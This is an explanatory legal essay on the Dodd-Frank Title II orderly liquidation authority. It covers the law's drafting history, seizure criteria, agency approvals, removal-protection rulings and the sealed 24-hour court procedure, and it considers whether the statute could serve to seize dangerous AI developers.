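# The Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority as a Template for Seizing Systemically Dangerous Firms

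## Where the orderly liquidation authority came from

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the "orderly liquidation authority", lets the US government take over a large failing financial company and wind it up outside the bankruptcy courts. The Treasury Secretary acts on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. If the company objects, a federal judge rules on the Secretary's request in a sealed proceeding that lasts at most 24 hours. The FDIC then becomes the company's receiver, taking legal control of the firm and its assets, paying creditors what it can and closing the firm down.

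As of late 2026, no Treasury Secretary has used the orderly liquidation authority. In *Too Scared to Use*, the law professor Jeffery Zhang (2026) asks why regulators did not use it even in the banking panic of March 2023. Because it has never been used, most claims about how Title II works in practice are predictions from its text or from the bank receiverships on which Congress modeled it. The drafting history therefore matters more than usual, including for anyone who wants to adapt the statute for other dangerous firms, such as AI developers. The first drafts did not include the feature that has drawn the most constitutional criticism, review by a judge within 24 hours.

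### What went wrong in 2008

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. It made long-term loans with money borrowed for short periods from other financial firms, pledging mortgage-backed securities and similar assets as collateral. According to Merrill and Merrill's *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2014), nobody could be sure what that collateral was worth once the housing bubble began to burst. Lenders asked for more and better collateral. Then, as rumors of insolvency spread, they stopped dealing with Lehman at all, much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run.

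Bankruptcy is supposed to stop a run, because a filing triggers an automatic stay that bars creditors from collecting while the court decides who gets what. But Congress had exempted several newer kinds of financial contract from the stay, including derivatives and repurchase agreements (short-term loans structured as a sale and buy-back of securities), so many of Lehman's counterparties could cash out. Credit markets froze within hours of the filing, and the Dow Jones index fell 504 points.

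Six months before Lehman fell, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $12.9 billion to Bear Stearns, another failing securities firm. The day after Lehman fell, the government began advancing money to the insurer AIG, which had almost $1 trillion in assets and customers in 140 countries. That support eventually reached $182 billion. Within weeks, Congress had created a $700 billion rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program.

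The government rescued some of these firms and let another go bankrupt because it had no law for closing them in an orderly way. Before 2010 the FDIC could wind up only the banks whose deposits it insured, as the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (2023) explains, so it could not wind up two big investment banks and a big insurer. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* (2018) describes the resulting choice, known as the "too big to fail" problem, as one between a bailout at taxpayers' expense and the destabilization of the financial system.

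Bailouts can give firms a reason to take more risk, because the owners keep the profits from risky bets while the public covers the losses. Economists call this moral hazard. Lenders also charge less to a firm that they expect the government to save. But the rescues cost less than most people remember. Zhang notes that AIG and most of the other firms repaid what they had borrowed, with interest, and that the rescue fund's lifetime cost was $31.1 billion out of $443.5 billion spent. That did little to improve public opinion of the bailouts. Voters had watched bankers keep their jobs while other people lost theirs, and politicians of both parties promised that there would be no more bailouts.

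Not everyone accepts that Lehman's bankruptcy filing caused the panic. A chapter on Title II in the Mercatus Center's *Reframing Financial Regulation* attributes that view to the law's sponsors. If they were wrong, an orderly way to close a single firm would not address the cause of the panic. Thomas Merrill, a Columbia law professor and one of the two Merrills above, testified about Title II to a House committee and attached a 2013 draft of their article. His *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II* lists three alternatives: break up the largest firms, make them borrow less, or repeal the exemptions from the automatic stay. According to the draft, the financial industry opposed all three, and neither the Treasury nor Congress seriously considered them. The remaining option was to create a special insolvency process for very large financial firms.

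### Two ways to close a failing firm

American law already had two such processes, one for banks and one for nearly everyone else.

Failed banks are handled outside ordinary bankruptcy because a similar process once served depositors badly. In the half century or so before the FDIC opened in 1933, winding up a failed bank took around six years, and depositors got back only part of their money at the end. Depositors who knew this rushed to withdraw their money at the first hint of trouble. The FDIC responded by acting quickly, and it has had plenty of practice. Zhang counts 3,520 bank failures since 1933 and only five calendar years without one.

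Merrill describes the usual sequence. A regulator sends the FDIC a "failing bank letter", or the FDIC spots the trouble itself. A team goes to the bank and confidentially reviews its assets and debts. The FDIC then chooses a strategy, most often a sale to a healthy bank, and possible buyers sign confidentiality agreements and bid through a secure website. The FDIC typically becomes receiver on a Friday afternoon. Over the weekend its staff seize the books and change the locks, and on Monday morning the branches open under a new owner. Nobody holds a public hearing or makes an announcement before the seizure, because a leak could start a run on the bank.

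A court reviews a bank's seizure afterward (ex post review), if at all, rather than before the government takes control (ex ante review). The bank typically has 30 days to ask a federal district court to remove the receiver. The statutes set no deadline for the judge and don't list which questions the judge may consider, and Merrill reads them as calling for a fresh decision on both the facts and the law. Banks hardly ever sue. By the time a judge could rule, the FDIC has already moved deposits and assets to someone else, and a bank that was sound when it was seized would probably not be sound after months of publicity about the seizure. Merrill thinks the right to sue still discourages regulators from seizing banks for illegitimate reasons. That seems plausible, though the effect is hard to measure when so few banks sue.

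In bankruptcy, by contrast, the company itself usually starts the case by filing a petition, and a judge then presides in open court. Creditors receive notice and can argue their side before the judge makes any decision that affects them much, and the losing side can appeal. The company may sell its assets and close under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, or restructure its debts and keep operating under Chapter 11. The process can take years.

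Under Article III of the Constitution, the judges who exercise the judicial power of the United States hold office for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. These protections are meant to keep politicians from punishing judges for their rulings. Bankruptcy judges have neither protection. They serve 14-year terms, and other judges can remove them. The usual justification for letting them decide cases is that they work as assistants, or "adjuncts", to the federal district courts, whose Article III judges refer cases to them and can take the cases back.

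### The Treasury's draft and the House bill

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner asked Congress for a new power over nonbank firms in March 2009. The first full text was the Treasury Department's *Resolution Authority for Large, Interconnected Financial Companies Act of 2009*, which came out that July and followed the bank model closely. It required two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the board of a second agency, normally the FDIC, to recommend action in writing. The Secretary, after consulting the President, then had to find that the company was in default or in danger of default, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability or the economy, and that government action would lessen the harm. This arrangement became known as "three keys" because three separate bodies have to agree. Merrill traces it to a 1991 banking statute that requires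 the same three bodies to agree before the FDIC may depart from the cheapest way of handling a failed bank.

Under the Treasury's draft, once those findings were made, the Secretary appointed the receiver without a judge's prior approval. The company then had 30 days to sue, either in its home district or in Washington, and the court had to decide "upon the merits" whether the receiver should be removed.

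The draft also would have let the FDIC lend to the company or buy its shares, and let the Secretary appoint a conservator instead of a receiver, but these options did not survive. A conservator takes control to keep a business going, and the Treasury wanted one to be able to return the company to "a sound and solvent condition". Title II as Congress passed it leads only to liquidation. The lack of an alternative may matter little when the company is already bankrupt, but it seems to matter much more when the firm is solvent and valuable.

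The House of Representatives largely adopted the Treasury's plan in its own bill, including the three required approvals, appointment by the Secretary and the right to sue within 30 days.

### The Senate's panel of bankruptcy judges

By April 2010 the Senate Banking Committee had a different plan, which kept the three keys and in effect added a fourth. The Secretary would have to petition a panel of three bankruptcy judges in Delaware, who would authorize the seizure if "substantial evidence" supported the finding that the company was in default or in danger of it. The panel could review only that finding. In its report the committee said that the threshold for using the power should be "very high", and that judicial review would help keep it there.

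Bankruptcy judges, unlike the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, are not used to working in secret. The Senate's drafters dealt with this by sealing the proceeding, making disclosure a crime and giving the panel 24 hours to decide. Merrill finds these limits jarring for anything called a court, but he thinks the choice of bankruptcy judges softened the constitutional problem. In his view, they differ little constitutionally from the hearing officers whom executive agencies employ, and nobody would be shocked if Congress told a Treasury hearing officer to decide one narrow question in a day.

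The Justice Department was less comfortable. On April 19, 2010, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent the Treasury an opinion titled *Constitutional Concerns Presented by Proposed Orderly Liquidation Authority Panel* (2010). The opinion starts from the panel's odd structure. The panel would sit inside a bankruptcy court and consist of bankruptcy judges, yet no Article III judge would supervise it, and it would issue binding rulings on what the Treasury Secretary could do. The lawyers could not tell which branch of government the panel belonged to, so they considered both possibilities and found a constitutional problem with each.

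One possibility is that the panel belonged to the executive branch. In that case its existence was probably constitutional, because Congress has wide latitude to assign disputes with the government to tribunals outside Article III and the panel's task was narrow, but the method of appointing its members probably was not. The Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, every principal officer of the United States; courts and department heads may appoint only inferior officers. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as people who are directed and supervised by someone with a presidential appointment. No executive official could overrule the Delaware panel or remove its members, so they could well be principal officers, yet the bill had the chief bankruptcy judge appoint them.

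If the panel belonged to the judicial branch, the appointments would look safer, because higher judges would supervise its members to some degree. But the other difficulty would be greater. Judges without life tenure or a protected salary would be making final decisions in the name of the courts, without the control that normally keeps a bankruptcy judge an adjunct. The panel would rely on the judiciary's reputation for impartiality, though its members would lack the protections that support that reputation. Appeals would not solve this, because the higher courts could consider only the same narrow question about default, under the same deferential standard.

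The department suggested two repairs. Congress could give the petitions to an Article III court, which could refer them to the panel and call them back, or it could put Article III judges on the panel. Either repair would answer both objections, but it would also bring in Article III's rule that federal courts decide only real "cases" and "controversies" between opponents. A company that had agreed to the receivership would not be an opponent. Courts do sometimes act on one side's request alone, as with search warrants, and the department explained that they can do so because somebody with an opposing interest can contest the result, then or later. It saw no obvious way for anyone to contest a receivership later under the Senate's bill, so it doubted that a court could hear a petition about a consenting firm.

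In a footnote, the lawyers left open whether 24 hours was too short, noting that in *Miller v. French* (2000) the Supreme Court had avoided deciding whether Congress can impose a very brief deadline on an Article III court. The department therefore recommended Article III judges as one fix without saying whether they could be held to the 24-hour deadline.

### The move to a district judge

On May 5, 2010, sixteen days after the opinion, Senator Christopher Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Banking Committee, offered an amendment for himself and Richard Shelby, its senior Republican. The amendment moved the decision from the bankruptcy panel to the Article III judges of the federal district court in Washington. Merrill found no explanation for the change of court. The amendment also added a second question for the court, whether the target was a financial company. It replaced "substantial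 evidence" with the "arbitrary and capricious" test, under which a judge asks whether the official's decision was reasoned and had some support, not whether it was right. It kept the secrecy and the 24-hour limit. Dodd presented the wider deal as a guarantee that large firms would really fail, with managers fired and shareholders taking losses.

The Justice Department's opinion probably explains why the Senate chose Article III judges. It had named them as a fix, and Congress adopted that fix within weeks. The department's concern about consenting companies also seems to have influenced the bill. The earlier Senate text made the Secretary petition the panel in every case, whereas Congress's *Title II--Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2010), the bill as it stood that June, sends the Secretary to court only when the company's board does not acquiesce or consent. Two such matches are unlikely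 to be a coincidence, but the opinion's influence is still an inference from the dates and the wording. It also does not explain why senators insisted so firmly on keeping a judge once the House objected.

The House objected when negotiators from the two chambers met in June to merge their bills. On June 17, House negotiators proposed dropping the court's advance approval, and the Senate refused without giving a reason. The House tried again on June 23, the Senate refused again the next day, and the House gave way. This sequence comes from the offers and counteroffers that Merrill cites in the 2013 draft. The article published in 2014 keeps the broader claim that the Senate added the requirement of a district judge "at the last minute".

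Merrill guesses that one senator may have demanded judicial approval in exchange for a vote. Dodd needed sixty votes to overcome a filibuster, several Democrats were wavering, and he needed at least two Republicans, one of whom was the newly elected Scott Brown of Massachusetts. The final Senate tally of 60 to 39 left no vote to spare, which fits this guess but would fit any demand by any senator equally well. No public record shows who wanted the judge or why. The Senate's negotiators may also, or instead, have just been defending a position that their chamber already held, since the committee had wanted judicial approval since at least April, on the stated ground that seizures should be rare.

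President Obama signed the act on July 21, 2010. Merrill has since urged Congress to return to the House's version, and much of the constitutional argument over Title II is about the replacement of that version.

### Sixteen years without a case

The law has faced opposition in Congress from the start. In June 2017 the House passed a bill that included a repeal of Title II, but the repeal did not become law. Title II came closest to being tested in March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank and the panic spread. Regulators guaranteed deposits above the insurance limit at the banks that failed, and the Federal Reserve used emergency powers to support the rest of the banking sector. That spring, Swiss regulators set aside their plan for winding up a giant bank and arranged a bailout for Credit Suisse.

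Zhang concludes from this that a tool that closes one firm at a time cannot calm a panic about all of them, and that officials in the middle of a panic will not use an untested tool when a bailout has worked before. His American evidence is weaker than it looks, since Title II does not cover insured banks and the FDIC could already seize Silicon Valley Bank under its older powers. The Swiss case supports him better because regulators had a plan for that specific bank and dropped it. Zhang proposes extending the regime to firms one size smaller, where a mistake would do less damage, so that regulators can practice before they need it.

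## Which firms can be seized, and on what findings

The government can use Title II only against a financial company that is failing. The statute's definitions exclude failing companies in other industries and any solvent company, however dangerous.

### What counts as a financial company

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for Title II, a "financial company" must have been organized under US federal or state law. It must also be one of the following:

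- a bank holding company, meaning a company that controls a bank
- a nonbank financial company that the Federal Reserve supervises because a council of regulators has designated it as important to the financial system
- any other company "predominantly engaged" in financial activities
- a subsidiary of any of these, if the subsidiary is itself predominantly engaged in financial activities and is not an insured bank or an insurance company

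A company is predominantly engaged in financial activities if those activities produce at least 85 percent of the consolidated revenue of the company and its subsidiaries. Under the FDIC's regulation, *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto* (eCFR), a company passes this test if it reached 85 percent in either of its last two fiscal years, or if all the facts and circumstances show that its financial revenue is at that level. The regulation's list of financial activities includes lending, insurance and securities dealing, as well as credit bureaus, real estate appraisal, couriers who carry checks, and financial data processing.

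Suppose a consumer lender had revenue of $20 billion in 2025, with $17.6 billion from interest and fees on loans and the rest from selling software. Because 88 percent of its revenue was financial, it is a financial company. If software sales grow and that share drops to 80 percent in 2026, the company still qualifies throughout 2027, because the share was above the threshold in one of its last two fiscal years.

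Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $40 billion, including $4 billion from processing financial data for banks. Its financial share is 10 percent, and it would need $34 billion of financial revenue to qualify. If it bought the lender, the combined share would be 36 percent, still too low to qualify. The government could then use Title II against the lender but not against its new parent.

Title I of the same act, which covers the supervision of large firms before they fail, has a looser test. According to an FDIC staff memo (2013), a company can qualify under Title I if 85 percent of either its revenue or its assets is financial, whereas Title II counts only revenue. A company that passes on assets alone could still come under Title II if the council of regulators designated it, but designations are rare. The council had designated four companies by April 2018, and the Congressional Research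 Service reported that only the insurer Prudential was still designated.

The definition leaves out government bodies, Farm Credit System lenders, and the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Title II also excludes insured banks.

### Default or in danger of default

The second limit is in the same section as the Secretary's findings, the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*. A company is "in default or in danger of default" if it meets any one of four conditions. An example firm with $100 billion in assets and $94 billion in debts can show how they differ. The $6 billion difference is its capital, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

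1. A bankruptcy case has begun, or is likely to begin promptly.
2. The company has suffered, or is likely to suffer, losses that will use up all or substantially all of its capital, and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this. For the example firm, a likely loss of $5.9 billion would probably be enough, even though the firm could still pay every creditor in full.
3. The company's assets are worth less than its obligations "to creditors and others", or are likely to be. A loss of $7 billion would leave the example firm with $93 billion to cover $94 billion of debt.
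4. The company cannot pay its obligations in the normal course of business, or is likely to become unable to, leaving aside any that are in genuine dispute. This can happen with all $6 billion of capital intact, if the assets are long-term loans and the firm's own lenders want their money tomorrow. Bear Stearns was in roughly this position in March 2008, when it could no longer refinance its short-term debt.

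All four conditions include the word "likely", so officials can act before a company has failed, but the prediction must be about the company's own finances. Harm to other people matters only if it creates debts that the company cannot pay. For example, if a company's product caused a disaster and the probable damages exceeded the company's assets, officials could argue that it met the third condition, which has no exception for disputed claims. No court has ruled on that reading, and it would be of little use to a government trying to prevent the disaster. An AI developer with money in the bank and willing investors meets none of the four conditions, regardless of what its models can do.

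### Eight items and seven findings

Before the Secretary can act, the recommending agencies must send a written recommendation covering eight items. The Secretary must then make seven findings, in consultation with the President. The table matches the two lists, and its middle column is an interpretation because Congress did not label the findings as fact or policy.

| What the Secretary must find | Fact or policy | What the agencies must cover in writing |
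|---|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | Fact, partly a forecast | Whether it is in default or in danger of default |
| Its failure, and its handling under other law, would have serious adverse effects on US financial stability | Forecast and policy | The effect of a default on financial stability; why bankruptcy is not appropriate |
| No viable private alternative can prevent the default | Fact, partly a forecast | How likely a private alternative is |
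| The effects on creditors, counterparties and shareholders are appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability | Policy | What those effects would be |
| Action under Title II would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its effectiveness, its cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness | Forecast and policy | The nature and extent of the action they recommend |
| A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order | Fact | Nothing |
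| The company is a financial company | Fact | Whether it meets the definition |

The eighth item is the effect of a default on low-income, minority or underserved communities. The Secretary does not have to make a finding about it.

If the company objects, the U.S. Code's rules for the sealed proceeding let a court review only the first and last findings in the table. These are two of the most factual findings, and the policy judgments are left to officials. A Title I case suggests how much this limit matters. MetLife, another large insurer, sued over its designation after a dozen meetings with the council and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the council had acted arbitrarily, in part because it had never estimated the losses that MetLife's distress would cause. The second finding in the table concerns a similar issue, but a company facing seizure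 under Title II cannot ask the judge to review it.

The second finding is the only one about danger to the public, and it concerns the harm that would follow if the company failed. With a dangerous AI developer, the worry is the harm it might do by continuing to operate. Congress could not fix this just by replacing "financial stability" with "national security", because the finding would still be about the consequences of insolvency.

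Under the statute, a Secretary who has made all seven findings "shall" seek the appointment of a receiver. In practice this duty is weak, because a Secretary who prefers a bailout can decline to make one of the findings.

### The three keys

Ordinarily, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC board each vote on whether to recommend a receivership, either on their own initiative or at the Secretary's request. Each recommendation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "then serving", which is five of the seven Federal Reserve governors and four of the five FDIC directors when every seat is filled. The Secretary must also decide in favor of the receivership.

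Congress assigned the second approval to a different body for two kinds of company. If the company or its largest US subsidiary is a securities broker or dealer, two-thirds of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve instead of the FDIC board. Lehman would probably have come under this rule. If the company or its largest US subsidiary is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead. That office is part of the Treasury, and its director is appointed by and subordinate to the Treasury Secretary, who gives the third approval. In both cases, the FDIC is only consulted. An insurance company itself still goes through its home state's insolvency process, but the FDIC may file the case in state court if the state regulator has not done so within 60 days.

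After a seizure, the Secretary has 24 hours to send congressional leaders and the two banking committees a written summary of the reasons. Within 60 days the FDIC must report on the company's finances, the plan for winding it down and the expected cost. It must publish that report online, apart from confidential material, and update it at least quarterly. The committees can call the FDIC and the company's main regulator to testify. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the basis for the decision and its likely effects. These reports could embarrass officials who acted on weak evidence, but the company cannot use them to undo the seizure.

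### How fast three agencies can agree

Title II's three-party approval process is untested, but officials have used a similar one under a 1991 banking rule known as the "systemic risk exception". Under that rule, the FDIC can protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit if the same three bodies agree by the same votes, even when that is not the cheapest way to handle a failed bank.

GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reconstructs how this worked in March 2023. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, and New York's closed Signature Bank that Sunday. Over the weekend, staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve collected figures on withdrawals from other banks and talked to companies that kept their payroll money in them. They gave six reasons for protecting all deposits:

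- runs on other banks
- pressure on those banks' cash
- less lending
- disruption to businesses
- lost confidence in the markets
- damage to the wider economy

Both boards voted unanimously. Treasury staff did their own analysis, based partly on bank filings that were more than two months old, and met with asset managers and venture capital representatives. The Secretary gave approval for both banks on Sunday, March 12. The process took about two days.

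So three agencies can agree over a weekend, but these decisions were easier than a contested seizure would be. State regulators had already closed both banks. The agencies were deciding whether to protect depositors, who were unlikely to object, and the Secretary had to make two findings instead of seven. Regulators also had examiners in frequent contact with banks at risk and could see withdrawals in close to real time. Officials judging an AI developer would need comparable access to information before they could make a well-founded decision that quickly.

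The weekend is weaker evidence that the agencies check one another. Before the FDIC board met, the agency's lawyers sent their draft materials to Treasury staff, among others, and incorporated revisions, so the Treasury could comment on a recommendation it would soon have to judge. This is sensible in an emergency, but it means the three approvals were not independent reviews of the evidence.

Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that Congress did not want regulators to create guarantees this broad without a joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) reports that the FDIC expects the guarantee to cost its insurance fund $16.7 billion, and raises the possibility that officials with broad emergency powers have "itchy trigger fingers". GAO found that the guarantee probably helped calm the panic, but could not separate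 its effect from that of an emergency lending program the Federal Reserve announced at the same time. Officials have invoked the exception six times, five of them during the 2008–2009 crisis. That count doesn't show whether the votes restrain anyone, because it leaves out any occasion when a board voted no or a Secretary decided not to ask.

### Whether the keys are independent

Three approvals are a stronger check than one only if the people giving them can refuse. The President can fire the Treasury Secretary at will. Whether the other two approvals are independent depends largely on whom else the President can fire, and the Supreme Court changed the law on that on June 29, 2026.

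In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The ruling probably extends to most agencies run by boards or commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset, the ABA Journal reported. An FDIC director or SEC commissioner who votes against the President's wishes now has little legal protection from removal.

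The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still make such agencies harder to control by requiring supermajority votes on boards balanced between the parties. The FDIC board looks like an example. Banking Dive notes that no more than three of its five directors may come from one party. On a full board, a two-thirds vote therefore needs at least one director from outside the President's party. This was the case in March 2023, when the unanimous FDIC vote under President Biden included two Republicans.

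Vacancies defeat this arrangement, because the two-thirds rule counts only serving members. In June 2026 the Democratic senators Warnock and Van Hollen (2026) complained to the White House that the FDIC and the SEC each had two open seats and no Democrats in leadership roles. The FDIC's three remaining members included Russell Vought, according to American Banker's *Travis Hill confirmed as FDIC chair*. Vought, who was also the White House budget director, sat on the board as acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two votes meet the two-thirds requirement on a board of three. The FDIC also had two empty seats for about nine months under Biden, although he nominated Republicans to fill them, according to American Banker. Congress could require two-thirds of all seats instead, but then a President or Senate that left seats empty could make a seizure impossible.

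The Federal Reserve is the only one of the three keys that the President cannot readily control. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, five Supreme Court justices upheld the rule that the President may remove a governor only for cause. The President must meet a "substantial threshold" and give the governor notice and a chance to respond. Governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, so a new President inherits most of the board.

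Even this protection may not fully cover Title II. The majority relied on the long American tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics, but recommending the seizure of a private company is not monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says it is still an open question how far the Federal Reserve may use executive power while its governors have this protection. A company resisting seizure might argue that the protected governors cannot take part. The government could reply that the governors only recommend seizure, and that the Secretary, whom the President can fire, makes the decision.

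The difficulty is greater for a law about AI developers, because the Federal Reserve has no obvious expertise in AI. Congress could give the Federal Reserve's vote to a new expert board, but it probably could not give the board's members the same protection from removal that Federal Reserve governors have. *Cook* is so far the only exception to *Slaughter*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for a founding-era precedent before allowing another. A board overseeing AI developers would have trouble finding one similar to the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which the Federal Reserve could cite.

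## The sealed petition and the 24-hour ruling

Once the Secretary has made the seven findings, the company can accept a receiver or fight the appointment in court. 12 U.S.C. § 5382 governs both options. No company has yet done either, so nobody knows how a judge would settle the questions the statute leaves open.

### Notice and consent

The Secretary must first notify the FDIC and the company. Although the process is secretive, the company learns of the proposed seizure before the judge rules and may argue against it at the hearing. Its employees, creditors and counterparties get no notice, as Merrill told the House committee. The statute doesn't require notice to shareholders or the public either.

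Dodd-Frank sets no minimum notice period, so the Secretary could notify the company at 5 p.m. and go to court at 6. A company that cannot pay its lenders would seldom be surprised, but it might have very little time to find lawyers and collect evidence.

If the board of directors "acquiesces or consents", the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. The statute doesn't define acquiescence or set a deadline for the board to answer, so it is unclear whether directors who are still debating have acquiesced. A careful Secretary would probably go to court if the board hadn't answered, because the company could later dispute that silence was consent.

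Directors have good reasons to consent to the receivership. Under section 5387, shareholders and creditors cannot hold them liable for acquiescing or consenting in good faith. This protection covers only the decision to accept the receiver, so it would not help a director sued by shareholders over reckless loans made the year before. Title II gives no such protection to directors who resist, although ordinary corporate law usually shields honest business decisions. Resisting also gains them little, perhaps a day or two and a narrow hearing. But a company that consents loses its right to appeal.

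The board of a plainly failing firm would probably consent. Consenting would be much harder for the directors of a solvent AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because their shareholders would have far more to lose and a stronger motive to argue that the directors had not consented in good faith.

### What the judge may decide

If the board refuses, the Secretary, acting through the Justice Department, petitions the federal district court in Washington, regardless of where the company is headquartered. The sealed petition must contain all relevant findings and the agencies' recommendation.

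The hearing is confidential, and the company may oppose the petition there. Section 5382 does not cover witnesses, document demands or the length of the hearing. Because the court has only 24 hours to rule, the hearing would most likely consist of lawyers arguing over a written record that the government had prepared.

The judge may review only the Secretary's findings that the target is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default, and decides whether each finding was arbitrary and capricious. That test comes from general administrative law. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an official typically fails it by ignoring an important part of the problem or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If the Treasury values a company's assets at $93 billion and the company values them at $97 billion,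 the judge decides whether the Treasury had a sensible basis for its figure, not which figure is correct.

According to GAO's *Bankruptcy* (2011), a report that Dodd-Frank required, the Secretary loses if either of the two findings is arbitrary. If both hold up, the judge must immediately authorize the Secretary to appoint the FDIC as receiver. Under the statute's text, the judge cannot attach conditions, order something milder than a receivership, or refuse because the seizure seems unwise.

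### Refusal, silence and appeal

A judge who finds the Secretary's determination arbitrary must immediately give the Secretary written reasons and an opportunity to amend and refile the petition. There is no limit on the number of attempts, and Congress told the court to write rules that preserve an "ongoing opportunity" to refile. Each new petition presumably starts a new 24-hour period, since the deadline runs from the court's receipt of "the petition", but the statute does not address the point. It also does not settle whether the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must vote again when the Secretary changes the findings that their recommendation supported.

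The Secretary can also appeal a refusal, or give up. A flow chart in GAO's *Bankruptcy* (2012) shows the company entering bankruptcy or another insolvency process if the Secretary does not refile. That is realistic for a company that was already failing. But a company that had persuaded the judge that it was solvent could carry on with its business, and nothing in section 5382 would force it into bankruptcy.

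If the judge has not ruled after 24 hours, the statute treats the petition as granted "by operation of law", the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, and the liquidation begins without further notice. The judge cannot extend the deadline, even if both sides want more time.

If a judge is still undecided in the twenty-third hour, waiting has the same effect as approving the seizure. The only way to get more time may be to refuse the petition, explain what evidence is missing and wait for the Secretary to refile. A judge could properly do that only if the gap in the evidence were serious enough to make the Secretary's finding arbitrary. Still, a judge might be more willing to refuse because the Secretary can refile any number of times, which makes refusal less drastic than it looks.

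No court may suspend the ruling during an appeal. A company that loses has 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. By then the FDIC controls the company, but the statute lets the old board of directors appeal in the company's name. The appeals court must treat the case as urgent, although it has no fixed deadline. It reviews the same two findings under the same deferential test. The loser then has 30 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Supreme Court may decline, and if it accepts, it may review only those two findings.

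A company can also appeal when the petition was granted because the judge did not rule within 24 hours. The appeals court might then have no reasoning from the judge to review and would have to work directly from the Secretary's papers. Section 5382 also has no provision for a company that wins its appeal months later, after the receiver has sold parts of the business.

Anyone who recklessly discloses the Secretary's determination, the petition or the existence of the court case faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The ban applies to officials as well as the company, and it has no stated end date and no written exception for talking to lawyers or lenders. Telling a lawyer can hardly be reckless, because the statute lets the company oppose the petition in court. Telling a potential lender is riskier, even though a promise of a loan could be the company's best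 evidence against the petition.

### The court's own rule

Congress gave the district court six months to write procedures for these cases. The judges adopted Local Civil Rule 85 on January 19, 2011, two days before the deadline. Much of the rule repeats the statute, but the original version, which GAO reprinted in full, also settled some practical matters.

The chief judge, or an acting chief judge, handles every petition. In November 2026 the chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was James Boasberg. The government must show that it has told the company the time of filing and given it copies of all the papers, or describe its efforts to do so. The second option suggests that a case could go ahead even if nobody at the company could be reached, which is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement of notice before the judge rules. Each side must supply a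 draft order for the judge to sign.

Under the original rule, if the government wins and the Secretary appoints the receiver, the court then asks the Secretary to justify keeping the papers sealed. The rule has no such step if the court refuses the petition, so the papers stay sealed until the court orders otherwise. A company that defeated a petition might therefore be unable to tell its own shareholders about it.

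The most disputed part of the rule required the Secretary to warn the court, in writing and under seal, at least 48 hours before filing a petition. Court officials told GAO that they needed the time because theirs was a smaller court that heard few business cases or large bankruptcies. In March 2011 the Treasury and the FDIC objected that a financial company could collapse too quickly for two days' warning.

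The agencies also worried that weekends could lengthen the process, because Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next business day. If the Secretary had warned the court at 7 p.m. on a Thursday, the 48 hours would have ended on Saturday evening. Rule 6 could have moved that deadline to Monday evening, giving the judge until Tuesday evening to rule. The process would then have taken five days instead of three, with markets open on three of those days instead of one.

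On July 6, 2011, the court amended the rule. The Secretary now has to give 48 hours' warning only "to the extent feasible", and weekends do not extend either the warning period or the 24-hour deadline. The Treasury and the FDIC told GAO that the changes addressed their concerns.

After the amendment, the judge gets 48 hours' warning to prepare when that is feasible, perhaps before the Secretary has made a final decision. Neither the statute nor the rule entitles the company to comparable warning.

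### A contested petition, hour by hour

Calder Credit is an invented lender with $100 billion in assets and $94 billion in debts. Most of its assets are long-term loans that it cannot sell quickly. On Thursday morning, its usual lenders refuse to renew their loans. It has $4 billion in cash and owes $15 billion the following Wednesday. The Federal Reserve and FDIC boards vote for a receivership on Friday afternoon.

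For a Friday evening filing, the Treasury arranges for a clerk to stay late, because the clerk's office closes at 4 p.m. and the 24 hours begin only when the court receives the petition. The original Rule 85 calls for paper copies and a CD-ROM in a package marked "Document Under Seal". Lawyers who cannot file a sealed document electronically must bring it in during office hours and may not use the overnight drop box, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sealed Civil Documents* (2014). That guidance is general and does not address Rule 85.

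In the timeline below, the law supplies the order of events and the 24-hour deadlines. The other times are invented.

| Time | Hours on the clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, noon | Not started | The Treasury warns the court that a petition is likely, 31 hours ahead because 48 was not feasible |
| Friday, 4:30 p.m. | Not started | The Secretary makes the seven findings and notifies the FDIC and Calder |
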